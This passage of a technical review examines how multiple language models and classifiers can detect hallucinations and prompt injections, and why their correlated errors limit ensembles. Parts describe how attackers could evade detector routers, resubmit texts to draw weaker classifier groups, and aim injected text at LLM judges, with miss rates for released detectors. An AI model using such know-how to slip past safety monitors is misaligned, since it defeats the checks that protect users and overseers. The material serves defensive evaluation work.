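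A router gives attackers another component to attack. *RerouteGuard* (2026) describes inputs written to change which model a router selects, and a detector router could have the same weakness. If SCOUT's selected fast detectors all classify a text as harmless, GPT-4o never checks it, so an attacker would benefit from getting a text past them. In the static test, only 2 of the 121 attacks that the fast detectors classified without GPT-4o got through. An attacker who could test texts against a copy of the system might find many more that do.

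BAGEL's random selection prevents an attacker from tuning a text to one fixed group of classifiers, but the attacker can send the same text again and hope for a weaker group. If only one of the nine classifiers recognises the attack and BAGEL draws a new random five each time, there is an 83% chance that at least one of three attempts avoids that classifier. If the draw depended on the text, identical copies would always get the same group, but a small change in wording could still produce a different one.

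CourtGuard's three roles run on one model and all read the attacker's text, so a text that misleads one may mislead the others.

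## Several models checking for hallucination

CourtGuard uses one model in three roles, which can't help much if that model has learned something false. Ding (2026) documents such errors in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*. For a university course, 53 people asked models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family hard four-option science questions, repeating each question 50 times. On several questions, everyone who worked on the question got the same wrong answer all 50 times. Asking the same model again would not have exposed these errors, but asking a different model might have, unless it had learned the same mistake.

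### One model asked many times

Self-consistency is the simplest way to use repeated answers. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. The model answers a question several times, writing out its reasoning, and the software keeps the most common final answer. This helps because mistakes in reasoning tend to lead to different wrong answers, while sound reasoning leads to the same right one. Using 40 answers per question raised the accuracy of Google's 2022 model PaLM on school maths problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. The method needs short final answers that software can easily compare, such as numbers.

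Semantic entropy extends the idea to ordinary sentences. It measures how uncertain a model is about the meaning of its answer, whatever the wording. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) had models answer each question ten times. Their software put two answers in the same group if each implied the other, and then calculated

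*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*,

where *pᵢ* is the share of answers in group *i*. The entropy *H* is zero if all the answers mean the same thing, and it rises as they scatter. A detector flags the answer if *H* exceeds a threshold.

One of their questions asks what the cancer drug sotorasib targets. The right answer is the protein variant KRAS G12C, but a model sometimes says G12D. Suppose six of ten answers say G12C, three say G12D and one says G12V. The entropy is

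−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.90,

which warns the user, and the majority vote picks the right answer. Now suppose all ten say G12D. The vote picks G12D, and the entropy is zero, exactly as it would be if all ten answers were right. Self-consistency therefore returns the false answer and semantic entropy raises no alarm.

Farquhar and colleagues say their method catches only arbitrary errors, which they call confabulations, and not errors a model has learned from its training data. On a mixture of both, semantic entropy scored a wrong answer above a right one 79% of the time, averaged over 30 combinations of tasks and models such as Llama 2, compared with 69% for entropy calculated from the exact wording. The method can also raise false alarms when it groups answers too strictly. In one case, it treated a model as uncertain because some answers gave a full date and others only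 the year.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured self-consistent errors separately from other errors in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They called an error self-consistent if 15 further answers all had the same meaning as the first. Semantic entropy scored a wrong answer above a right one 82% to 92% of the time for the other errors, but only 36% to 54% of the time for self-consistent ones, which is around chance or worse. It can fall below chance because self-consistent errors, by definition, hardly vary in meaning, while some right answers do.

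Tan and colleagues tested fairly small models from 2024, but larger models may not solve the problem. Across nine sizes of Qwen and Llama models, inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. In Ding's data, when at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time, compared with 36% for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini on the same set of questions. These questions were very hard and a few of the official answers may be mistaken, so the rates would be lower in everyday use. *The Confidence Manifold*, a 2026 paper, reports a similar weakness on questions about common misconceptions, where semantic entropy scored wrong answers above right ones only 58% of the time.

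### Comparing the answers of different models

Two models can expose each other's self-consistent errors only if those errors differ. Tan and colleagues found some encouraging evidence that they do. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

*Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (Till, Smeaton and colleagues, October 2025) presents a method based on this idea. It uses a team of models, which the paper calls a consortium, and each model generates an equal share of a fixed number of answers, usually 40. The method pools these answers, selects the most common one, and uses the entropy of the pool to measure how uncertain that answer is.

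Suppose four models each answer the sotorasib question ten times. One always answers G12D, and the other three always answer G12C, which is correct. Of the 40 pooled answers, 30 are correct, so the correct answer wins with an entropy of 0.56. Sampled alone, the model that answers G12D would have an entropy of zero. But if three of the four models always gave the same wrong answer, that answer would win, and the entropy would again be 0.56.

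Till and colleagues drew their teams from 15 models with 6 to 141 billion parameters, including Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma models. Newer models have since replaced them all. The 11 tasks covered school maths, graduate-level science, common misconceptions and eight subjects from a standard knowledge test. Each team was compared with its best member, which made all 40 attempts on its own. In the table, the detection score is how often a wrong answer has higher entropy than a right one, and changes are relative to the best member's score.

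| How the team was chosen | Change in accuracy | Teams more accurate than best member | Change in detection score | Teams detecting better than best member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and similar in ability | +1.3% | 92% | +1.8% | 92% |
| Strong only | +1.4% | 95% | +1.2% | 81% |
| Similar in ability only | +1.2% | 90% | +0.9% | 68% |
| At random | +0.2% | 66% | −4.0% | 8% |

These gains are small, but they are measured against the team's best model, which a developer often can't identify in advance. Compared with the median member, teams of strong, similar models gained 3.7% in accuracy and 5.6% in detection. Till and colleagues report no false-positive or false-negative rate at a fixed threshold, so a developer would still have to measure how many sound answers a team flags.

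The random teams show the effect of a weak member. Suppose a strong model gives the right answer 20 times out of 20, and a weak one spreads its 20 answers evenly over four options. The right answer still wins, with 25 of the 40 votes, but the entropy rises from zero to 1.07, which is higher than in the earlier example where the model was unsure. A weak member therefore harms detection more than accuracy, which fits the last row of the table. Detection doesn't fail completely, because near-unanimous agreement is hard to reach in a mixed team and so is more trustworthy when it occurs.

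Splitting 40 attempts among a team of models usually costs less than giving them all to the team's strongest model, which tends to be the most expensive. In the example Till and colleagues plot, the team was cheaper and better than any of its models used alone. But 40 answers to every question still cost far more than one, so the saving matters only to someone who already planned to sample repeatedly.

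A small check of shared errors by Ding is less encouraging than Tan and colleagues' 9.6%. It compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 of the science questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 questions and chose the same wrong option on ten of them, or 71%, where chance would give 38%. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 chose the same wrong option on six of the 12 questions they both got wrong, which could be coincidence. The two studies' percentages are not directly comparable, because Tan and colleagues counted all of one model's self-consistent errors, including those on questions the larger model got right, while Ding counted only questions that both models got wrong. A second model can therefore expose many errors by answering correctly, but when it is also wrong, it is quite likely to choose the same wrong answer.

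### Voting on real conversations

Several models can also each read a finished reply and vote on whether it is sound. Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (October 2025) tested this in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*. They used 400 conversations that people had with 25 language models in 2023. Each conversation had two questions and two replies, and human annotators found hallucinations in 251 of the 800 replies.

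Six models then judged each reply, and Ren and colleagues combined their verdicts by majority vote in three different groups. The false-positive rates below follow from the published precision and recall.

| Detector | Hallucinations missed | Sound replies flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 8% | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54% | 16% | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% | 19% | 0.52 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 50% | 19% | 0.52 |
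| Gemma 3 27B | 28% | 28% | 0.62 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 35% | 17% | 0.64 |
| Gemma, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.1 | 34% | 20% | 0.63 |
| Gemma, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 | 36% | 20% | 0.61 |
| All except Mistral | 42% | 17% | 0.59 |

The groups' F1 scores varied less than those of the single models, ranging from 0.59 to 0.63 compared with 0.38 to 0.64. But no group had a higher F1 than Qwen 3 alone. The best group caught three more hallucinations than Qwen 3 but raised 16 more false alarms.

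Correlated errors explain much of this. If the five models in the largest group had raised false alarms independently, a majority would have flagged about 6% of the sound replies, but the majority actually flagged 17%. Some of those alarms may have been correct, since the three annotators agreed only moderately and a single annotator labelled the second half of the conversations. An error that the annotator missed and several models flagged would count as a shared false alarm.

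### Comparing answers or voting on verdicts

Till and colleagues' models answered each question without seeing any other answer, whereas Ren and colleagues' models all read the same reply, so a plausible falsehood in it could mislead several of them at once.

A majority vote is less likely to produce a wrong result when the models answer the question themselves than when they judge whether a reply is sound. Suppose three models are each right 60% of the time, independently. If they judge the reply, at least two are wrong 35% of the time, and because there are only two possible verdicts, their wrong votes agree and decide the result. If they answer the question themselves and every wrong answer is different, no wrong answer can get two votes. In that 35% of cases, all three answers differ, which is itself a warning. Real models often give the same wrong answer, as Ding found, so the advantage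 is smaller in practice.

Comparing answers works only if software can tell whether they match. Till and colleagues therefore used multiple-choice and maths questions. The replies in the real conversations averaged 134 tokens and could contain many claims. In 85 of the 251 hallucinations, the reply also didn't fit the user's request, for example by describing a drug when the user had asked how to make it. Having several models answer the question would not necessarily reveal that kind of fault.

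To check longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues divided 21 GPT-4 biographies into 150 factual claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and checked whether new answers agreed with the claim. Several models could do this together, but that would multiply the number of calls, and Till and colleagues did not try it. The two October 2025 studies used different models and data, so we can't tell how much of the difference between their results comes from the combination method and how much from the questions.

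### Decision models and cascades

A decision model chooses from verdicts that the developer has defined and returns a probability for each. It is fast and cheap because it doesn't write text. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, October 2026) compared five such models with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, an ordinary generative model, on 9,852 test items from six datasets, covering five types of hallucination.

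Liu and colleagues combined the three best decision models for each type in three ways. A majority vote runs all three. Arbitration runs two and adds the third only if they disagree, so it always gives the same verdict as the vote, at about half the cost. A confidence cascade runs the best model first and passes along only the items that model is least confident about. The table gives balanced accuracy, which weights the two error rates equally.

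| Type of hallucination | Best decision model | GPT-6 Sol | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts a known fact | 78.9% | 81.6% | 82.2% |
| Invents or overstates a fact | 82.7% | 82.0% | 84.6% |
| Conflicts with or goes beyond a supplied source | 82.7% | 82.7% | 84.6% |
| Contradicts itself | 73.3% | 77.1% | 73.3% |
| Breaks an instruction | 71.1% | 78.9% | 71.8% |

The majority vote beat the best single model by only about one percentage point on the first two types and did worse than it on the other three. The vote gives weaker models equal weight even when the best model is confident, while the cascade uses them only in doubtful cases. On the first three types, the cascade worked best when the first model passed 20% to 30% of the items to other models. It then cost 1% to 3% as much as GPT-6 Sol and took about a fifth as long.

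Liu and colleagues chose these shares using the same items they report results on, which favours the cascade. When they chose the shares on four fifths of the data and tested on the rest, balanced accuracy fell by at most half a point. They still picked the three models and their order using all the data, so results on a developer's own texts could be somewhat worse.

The cascade added little or nothing when a text contradicted itself or broke an instruction. In these two cases, the models' confidence predicted their accuracy less well, and their errors overlapped more. The best decision model (from Perplexity) and GPT-6 Sol were both wrong on the same 4% of items when a source was supplied, compared with 11% to 13% of items in these two cases.

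A cascade also needs a first model whose confidence falls when it is likely to be wrong. GPT-6 Sol would be a poor choice because it reported at least 90% confidence in 88% of its decisions and in 69% of its errors. Four of the five decision models reported confidence that high in only 10% to 30% of their errors.

### Checking against a source or against world knowledge

Some judges compare a reply with a source the developer supplies, as OpenAI's check for unsupported claims does. Without a source, the judge relies on its training. Judges can find other hallucinations from the text or the user's instructions alone. The table gives error rates for Perplexity's decision model and GPT-6 Sol.

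| Evidence the judge needs | Dataset | Perplexity: missed | Perplexity: false alarms | GPT-6 Sol: missed | GPT-6 Sol: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied source | RAGTruth | 31% | 3% | 6% | 29% |
| World knowledge (false facts) | FAVABench | 28% | 42% | 17% | 48% |
| World knowledge (false facts) | HADTest | 41% | 6% | 28% | 12% |
| World knowledge (invented facts) | FAVABench | 56% | 16% | 41% | 22% |
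| World knowledge (invented facts) | HADTest | 8% | 3% | 8% | 7% |
| The text itself | ContraDoc | 45% | 5% | 31% | 13% |
| The text itself | ROSCOE | 58% | 7% | 63% | 7% |
| The user's instructions | IF-RewardBench | 41% | 17% | 14% | 28% |

Both models in the first row had the same balanced accuracy, 82.7%, with a supplied source, but Perplexity's model missed many more hallucinations and GPT-6 Sol raised many more false alarms. If one reply in 20 contained an unsupported claim, about 53% of the alarms from Perplexity's model would be real, compared with 15% of GPT-6 Sol's. Perplexity's model would suit a heavily used assistant whose users would ignore constant warnings, while GPT-6 Sol would suit a medical or legal draft that a person was going to check anyway.

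Perplexity's model also caught a smaller share of the RAGTruth replies with one marked error (57%) than of those with three or more (96%). GPT-6 Sol caught 91% of the replies with one error. The one-error figures are more relevant to an email that gets one delivery date wrong.

The results for world knowledge vary too much between datasets to give one reliable rate. Both judges had a higher balanced accuracy on HADTest than on FAVABench. GPT-4o inserted a single error into each hallucinated reply in HADTest, while FAVABench contains errors that ChatGPT and Llama models made in their own replies. Inserted errors may be easier to spot, which would also help explain why the judges in Ren and colleagues' study did so poorly on real conversations. But the datasets also differ in subjects and labelling rules.

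Checking a reply against a source doesn't guarantee that the reply is true. If a supplier's email gives the wrong delivery date, a reply that repeats it passes the check. Conversely, Liu and colleagues told the judges to flag claims that the source doesn't support, even if they are true. That rule is right for summarising a contract, but it would create unwanted alarms in an assistant that should also use general knowledge.

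### A theorem on majority voting

Majority votes did little to improve real judges in these tests, but *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Rautenberg and Schippkus, January 2026) presents a theorem that they can reduce errors as far as a developer likes. In their procedure, a model answers one question many times. A judge accepts or rejects each answer, and *K* further judges vote on the accepted ones. The software then picks at random from the answers that a majority approves.

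Let *q* be the chance that one judge accepts a wrong answer. If the judges err independently and *K* is odd, the chance that a majority accepts it is

*Q*(*K*) = Σ C(*K*, *i*) *qⁱ*(1 − *q*)*ᴷ*⁻*ⁱ*, summed over *i* > *K*/2.

C(*K*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* judges from *K*. If *q* is below one half, *Q*(*K*) is at most e^(−2*K*(½ − *q*)²), so it shrinks exponentially as the developer adds judges.

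In one of their tests, the model answered correctly 46% of the time, and each judge accepted 75% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones. With only the first judge, right answers pass at a rate of 0.46 × 0.75 = 0.345 and wrong ones at 0.54 × 0.25 = 0.135, so 28% of the accepted answers are wrong. A majority of five further judges accepts 89.6% of the right answers that reach it and 10.4% of the wrong ones. The share of wrong answers among those that pass is then

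(0.135 × 0.104) / (0.345 × 0.896 + 0.135 × 0.104) = 0.043, or 4.3%.

With 17 further judges, it falls to 0.5%.

The experiment matched these predictions, but the judges were simulated. A program reversed the true label at random 25% of the time, separately for each judge. This guaranteed that the judges' errors were independent, so the experiment confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show that real judges behave this way.

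Rautenberg and Schippkus argue that starting each call with an empty context makes the calls independent. This prevents one call from influencing the next, but every call still uses the same model and shares its errors. The model will accept some wrong answers on almost every call and others on almost none, even if it accepts 25% on average. Suppose the judges always accept one wrong answer in five, and accept each of the others independently 6.25% of the time. Each judge still accepts 25% of wrong answers. But with 17 further judges, 24% of the answers that pass are now wrong instead of 0.5%, and adding more judges would barely change that.

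The condition that *q* is below one half can also fail. Perplexity's model missed 56% of the FAVABench replies with invented facts, and a majority vote of independent judges with that miss rate would miss even more.

### Text aimed at the checker

None of these tests involved an attacker, but LLM judges that check for hallucination are as exposed to prompt injection as other checkers that read untrusted text. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, and *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) report that injected text can change an LLM judge's verdict.

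Some newer generative judges become more accurate when a wrong response includes text addressed to the judge. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (November 2026) tested this by having judges compare pairs of responses in which the wrong one contained such text. When the text claimed that someone had already verified the response, the accuracy of Anthropic's Haiku rose from 74.6% to 88.1%, apparently because it treated the claim as evidence against the response. Crude attempts to get a bad answer approved may therefore fail against such judges. However, if a judge distrusts any response that contains such a note, an attacker might be able to get a correct answer rejected by adding one.

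An attacker can also get a false claim past the judge without addressing it. If the attacker puts a false price in an email and the assistant repeats it, a judge that compares the reply with that email will find the claim supported. Adding judges that read the same email wouldn't help, because each would correctly find that the reply matches it.

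## A nine-judge panel: how often models make the same mistakes

Several judges can return the same wrong verdict even when the source they check against is accurate. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how often this happens in a panel of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The paper appeared in May 2026, and newer models have since replaced most of those it tested, but a follow-up in September gave much the same result.

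### The task

Each judge read two short texts and decided whether the first supported the second, contradicted it or left it open. This is much like checking a claim against its source. If a supplier's email gives the 12th as the delivery date, it contradicts a draft reply that says the 14th, and it leaves open another draft's claim that delivery is free. A check for unsupported claims should flag both drafts.

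Kohli took 1,000 pairs of texts from MNLI, a standard collection. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted their most common label as the right answer. The sample gave equal weight to pairs with low, medium and high human disagreement, so many are ambiguous. Only 179 had a label that at least 80% of people chose. The judges' accuracy ranged from 64.4% for GPT-4o-mini to 71.8% for Qwen3-32B.

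### From correlated errors to effective votes

Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the shares of items that two judges get wrong, and *p*₁₂ the share that both get wrong. The correlation of their errors is

φ = (*p*₁₂ − *p*₁*p*₂) / √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

The correlation between two judges' errors, φ, is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. Across the 36 pairs of judges, φ averaged 0.391. Two judges that are each wrong on 32% of items would both be wrong on about 10% if their errors were independent, but on about 19% with a correlation of 0.391.

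The effective number of votes converts this average into a number of independent judges. Score each judge 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and suppose that every judge's score has variance σ² and every pair has correlation φ. The average score of *k* judges then has variance

(σ² / *k*) × (1 + (*k* − 1)φ).

The average score of *n* independent judges has variance σ² / *n*. Setting the two equal and solving for *n* gives

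*n*_eff = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ).

For Kohli's panel, *n*_eff is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. As *k* grows, *n*_eff approaches 1/φ, so a panel with this average correlation could not exceed about 2.6 effective votes, however many judges it had. Five judges already provide 1.96 effective votes.

The formula treats all pairs as equally correlated, but the real correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. A second method without this assumption gave 2.16.

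### Condorcet's theorem and the missing accuracy

The usual argument for panels goes back to a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a group decides between two options by majority vote, and each voter is independently right with the same probability. If that probability is above one half, a larger group is more likely to be right, and its accuracy approaches 100% as it grows. If the probability is below one half, adding voters makes the group less accurate.

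The majority vote of nine independent voters who are each right 68% of the time would be right 87% of the time. With three labels, the right one can win more easily because the wrong votes can split between the other two. Kohli simulated independent judges that confused the same labels as the real ones, at three levels of difficulty, and their majority was right about 94% of the time. The real judges' majority was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single judge at 71.8%.

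All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. On the 319 pairs where all nine gave the same label, they were right 90.9% of the time. When they disagreed at all, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time. Disagreement is therefore a useful warning, but agreement is much weaker evidence than it would be from nine independent judges.

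Some of the shared errors are debatable, because on 22 of the 51 pairs fewer than half of the people chose the label that Kohli counted as right. But ambiguity can't explain everything, since the panel had only 2.67 effective votes even on the 179 clearest pairs. Kohli also measured difficulty by human disagreement, so a pair that people find easy and models find hard adds to the gap. Extra judges don't help in either case, so the distinction hardly matters to a developer.

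Kohli repeated the test on three other datasets. SNLI uses the same three labels. In AlphaNLI, the judge picks the more likely explanation of what happened between two events, and in RewardBench it picks the better of two responses.

| Test | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
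| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The best judge clearly beat the panel on all three. The panel's lead on MNLI is two items in 1,000, and Kohli had to break 11 ties arbitrarily.

Giving more accurate judges more weight hardly helped. It raised accuracy on MNLI from 72.0% to 72.2% and made no difference on the other three datasets, even though Kohli used the right answers to set the weights. A method that estimates each judge's reliability without the right answers did worse than a plain majority vote on MNLI (70.7%) and slightly better on AlphaNLI (89.5%). Weights based on the correlations raised RewardBench accuracy to 94.1% but lowered AlphaNLI accuracy to 86.2%.

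Changing the prompt didn't help either. Rewording the question or reversing the order of the labels barely changed the number of effective votes. When the judges reasoned in writing before answering, the number of effective votes fell to 1.94 and the panel's accuracy fell to 69.2%.

### The average judge or the best judge

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known evidence in favour of panels. It compared GPT-4, then the usual judge, with a panel of three smaller models (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5). The judges decided whether answers to factual questions matched a reference answer. The table shows their agreement with human judges as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

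| Question set | GPT-4 | Average of the three small judges | Best of the three | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.627 | 0.736 | 0.749 | 0.763 |
| TriviaQA | 0.841 | 0.885 | 0.902 | 0.906 |
| HotpotQA | 0.830 | 0.840 | 0.873 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three sets at between a seventh and an eighth of the cost. But each small model on its own also beat GPT-4 on Natural Questions and TriviaQA, so much of the gain came from replacing a judge that did this task poorly. GPT-4 did poorly partly because of its prompt, and telling it not to overthink raised its score on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725.

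Kohli reconciles the two studies by saying that Verga and colleagues compared their panel with the average judge. This isn't quite right, because they mainly compared it with GPT-4 and also published each member's score. The panel narrowly beat its best member on two sets and lost to it on the third. It beat the average member by 0.02 to 0.03 on all three.

Kohli's results support a similar conclusion. The nine judges averaged 67.5% on MNLI, and the panel scored 4.5 percentage points above that average and 0.2 points above the best judge. A panel is useful to a developer who can't tell which judge is best, but a few hundred labelled examples are usually enough to find a single judge that does about as well for a fraction of the cost.

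Those examples must come from the developer's own task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best judge on SNLI, but it scored 68.3% on MNLI, 3.7 points below the panel. Kohli also chose each best judge using the same items used to measure its accuracy, which slightly inflates its measured accuracy.

Panels can lose by more than this when their members share a misconception. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, against 90.5% for the best model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, so the right answer was often in the minority.

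A panel also helps when judges grade output from models like themselves. Verga and colleagues found that individual judges were too generous to their own model's answers, and that the gap between the panel's scores and human scores varied less than it did for any single judge. A developer whose checker comes from the same family as the drafting model might therefore benefit from a panel, even if overall accuracy stays the same.

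### Why models share errors

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked for the causes of shared errors across more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% at random.

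Models agreed more on wrong answers if they came from the same company, shared an architecture or were similar in size. More accurate models also agreed more, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for the other factors. A developer who upgrades every judge to a stronger model may therefore get fewer errors, but the judges may share a larger proportion of them. Together, these factors explained between a third and three fifths of the variation between pairs. Two models from Google and Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer 99.9% of the time when both were wrong.

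Shared errors also distort a checker's assessment of a model. Kim and colleagues graded models against another model's answers. This judge overrated models less accurate than itself, particularly those from its own company, because it marked wrong answers as right whenever it would have made the same mistake.

Choosing judges from different companies helps only a little. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation was 0.44 within families and 0.39 across them, and the three most correlated pairs were all between judges from different families. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the effective votes from 2.18 to 1.93.

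Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why lower correlation may bring so little. Rearranging the definition of φ gives the share of false claims that two checkers both accept:

*p*₁₂ = *p*₁*p*₂ + φ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Suppose two checkers each accept 20% of false claims, and the correlation between their errors (φ) is 0.39. Both will then accept the same false claim 10.2% of the time. Halving the correlation reduces this to 7.1%, but halving each checker's error rate reduces it to 4.5%. In tests on 15 open models, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with one method of reading the models' verdicts. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another method it rose slightly.

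Newer models haven't solved the problem. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) tested 32 models from ten companies, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, on MNLI, SNLI and AlphaNLI. Together they had between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes, which implies average correlations of 0.43 to 0.49, higher than the 0.33 to 0.39 for Kohli's nine. However, the count depends on the panel's purpose. The 32 judges did as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people at reproducing how human opinion divides on each item.

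Li and colleagues did find a better way to choose small panels. They started with the five or seven most accurate models and replaced up to two of them with weaker models whose errors overlapped less. Accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points in all eight cases they tried, including a collection of online comments. They chose and tested the panels on the same items, so gains on new data would probably be smaller.

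### From ambiguous sentences to attacks

Kohli's results apply most directly to checks for unsupported claims, because the judges in the study did almost the same task. The results are consistent with the small gains from majority votes in the hallucination tests described earlier. Injection detection differs because an attack isn't an ambiguous sentence on which reasonable people disagree, and because an attacker can search for inputs that several detectors miss. The 2.18 figure is therefore not an estimate for a stack of security detectors.

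The formula can also mislead when errors are rare. Suppose a judge misses 1% of attacks, a classifier misses 40%, and both miss 0.8%. The correlation is only 0.08, which gives 1.85 effective votes out of two. But the classifier catches only a fifth of the attacks the judge misses, whereas it would catch three fifths if their errors were independent. A developer should measure the share of the judge's misses that the classifier catches, and measure overlap in false alarms separately.

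With three or more detectors, correlations between pairs don't determine how many attacks get past all of them. Suppose three detectors each miss half of all attacks and no two have correlated errors. If all three are independent, they all miss 12.5% of attacks. But if every attack gets past either exactly one detector or all three, they can all miss 25% with the same pairwise correlations. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found a similar gap. All 67 models in the study failed on 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%, while a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. Seventeen is a small number, but joint failures matter because an any-vote ensemble, which flags an input if any detector does, misses exactly the attacks that all its detectors miss.

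Different kinds of detector seem more likely to make different errors than nine language models are. The Qwen judge that Liu tested was much better at catching attacks through code than at catching injections that changed how the assistant answered the user's question. Sheltron, a small classifier, showed the opposite pattern, catching 16% of one group of code attacks and 87% of those injections. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that, on one kind of indirect injection, a Qwen judge scored an attack above a harmless text 91% of the time. Two trained classifiers did so 62% and 42% of the time, where chance is 50%.

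However, different kinds of detector can share a weakness. Most of Liu's classifiers and both judges caught at most 20% of injections that asked for an unrelated, harmless task. Detectors that make different errors don't necessarily combine well either. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, one classifier caught only 8% of indirect injections with a 4.2% false-positive rate, while another flagged 99.8% of attacks and 82.4% of harmless texts. Combining the two with an any-vote rule would flag at least 82.4% of harmless texts.

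There is only weak evidence that activation probes make errors independent of judges' errors, though they seem a promising complement because they don't rely on what a model writes. When Gorbett and colleagues used probes instead of written answers to get models' verdicts on factual claims, the share of false claims that two models both accepted fell from 13.3% to 9.1%. Almost all of the improvement came from the probes' greater accuracy, and their errors were at least as correlated as those of the written answers. The study compared probes with other probes, so it doesn't show how often a probe and a text classifier would miss the same attack.

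Some of the overlap in errors comes from the attacks and the protected model rather than the detectors. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested safeguards separately and found that they tended to fail on the same harmful requests, but no pair's failures overlapped clearly more than those in two runs of the same attack with no safeguard. Using a different kind of detector can't remove this part of the overlap.

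A deterministic check is the most likely to make different errors from a model judge, because it doesn't interpret language. A list of permitted recipients will stop a message to an unknown address even if nine judges consider it routine. None of these studies measured the correlation between such a rule's errors and a judge's. An attacker may also find a separate gap in each layer, as EchoLeak showed, so layers with unrelated weaknesses make an attack harder to build but not impossible.

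## Released detectors re-tested under changed and adaptive attacks

Measurements of how often two detectors miss the same attacks hold only for the kinds of attack tested. *Confidently Wrong* (Md Anas Biswas, June 2026) changed the kind of attack but kept the detectors and their thresholds the same. It tested the publicly downloadable ProtectAI v2 and two sizes of Meta's PromptGuard 2, also publicly downloadable, along with an LLM judge built on Qwen2.5-7B.

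### One threshold, four kinds of attack

Biswas set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of 399 harmless prompts from deepset, a public collection of prompts addressed directly to a model, and kept that threshold for every test. The attacks were 263 direct injections from the same collection, 396 jailbreaks, and 210 instructions planted in documents. Sixty of the planted instructions added scams or misinformation to the model's answer. The other 150, which Biswas calls hijacks, changed what the model did with the document, for example making it answer in another language or in emoji.

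| Detector | Direct injections missed | Jailbreaks missed | Planted scams and misinformation missed | Planted hijacks missed | Harmless documents flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 55% | 14% | 65% | 69% | 40% |
| PromptGuard 2 (86 million parameters) | 53% | 1% | 22% | 69% | 15% |
| PromptGuard 2 (22 million parameters) | 84% | 8% | 90% | 97% | 3% |
| Qwen judge | 31% | 8% | 47% | 81% | 0.1% |

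All four detectors did best on jailbreaks and worst on hijacks. ProtectAI was supposed to flag only 1% of harmless text, but it flagged 40% of the harmless documents and still missed most of the planted instructions.

The three classifiers' thresholds were between 0.004 and 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1, so every attack they missed scored below 3%. A developer would naturally read such a score as "almost certainly safe". The miss rates in the table, from 1% to 97%, are therefore also the rates at which real attacks received scores this low. The judge's missed attacks scored even closer to zero.

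Biswas summarises this with a severity measure, the average of 1 − *p* over the missed attacks, where *p* is the detector's score. Severity was between 0.99 and 1.00 wherever there were enough misses to calculate it. Low thresholds make such high values unsurprising, since a threshold of 0.004 guarantees a severity of at least 0.996. The larger PromptGuard's missed attacks in documents scored about 0.002 on average, half its threshold, as they would if the scores were spread evenly below it. There is stronger evidence of severe misses for ProtectAI, whose missed attacks scored on average a quarter of its threshold or less.

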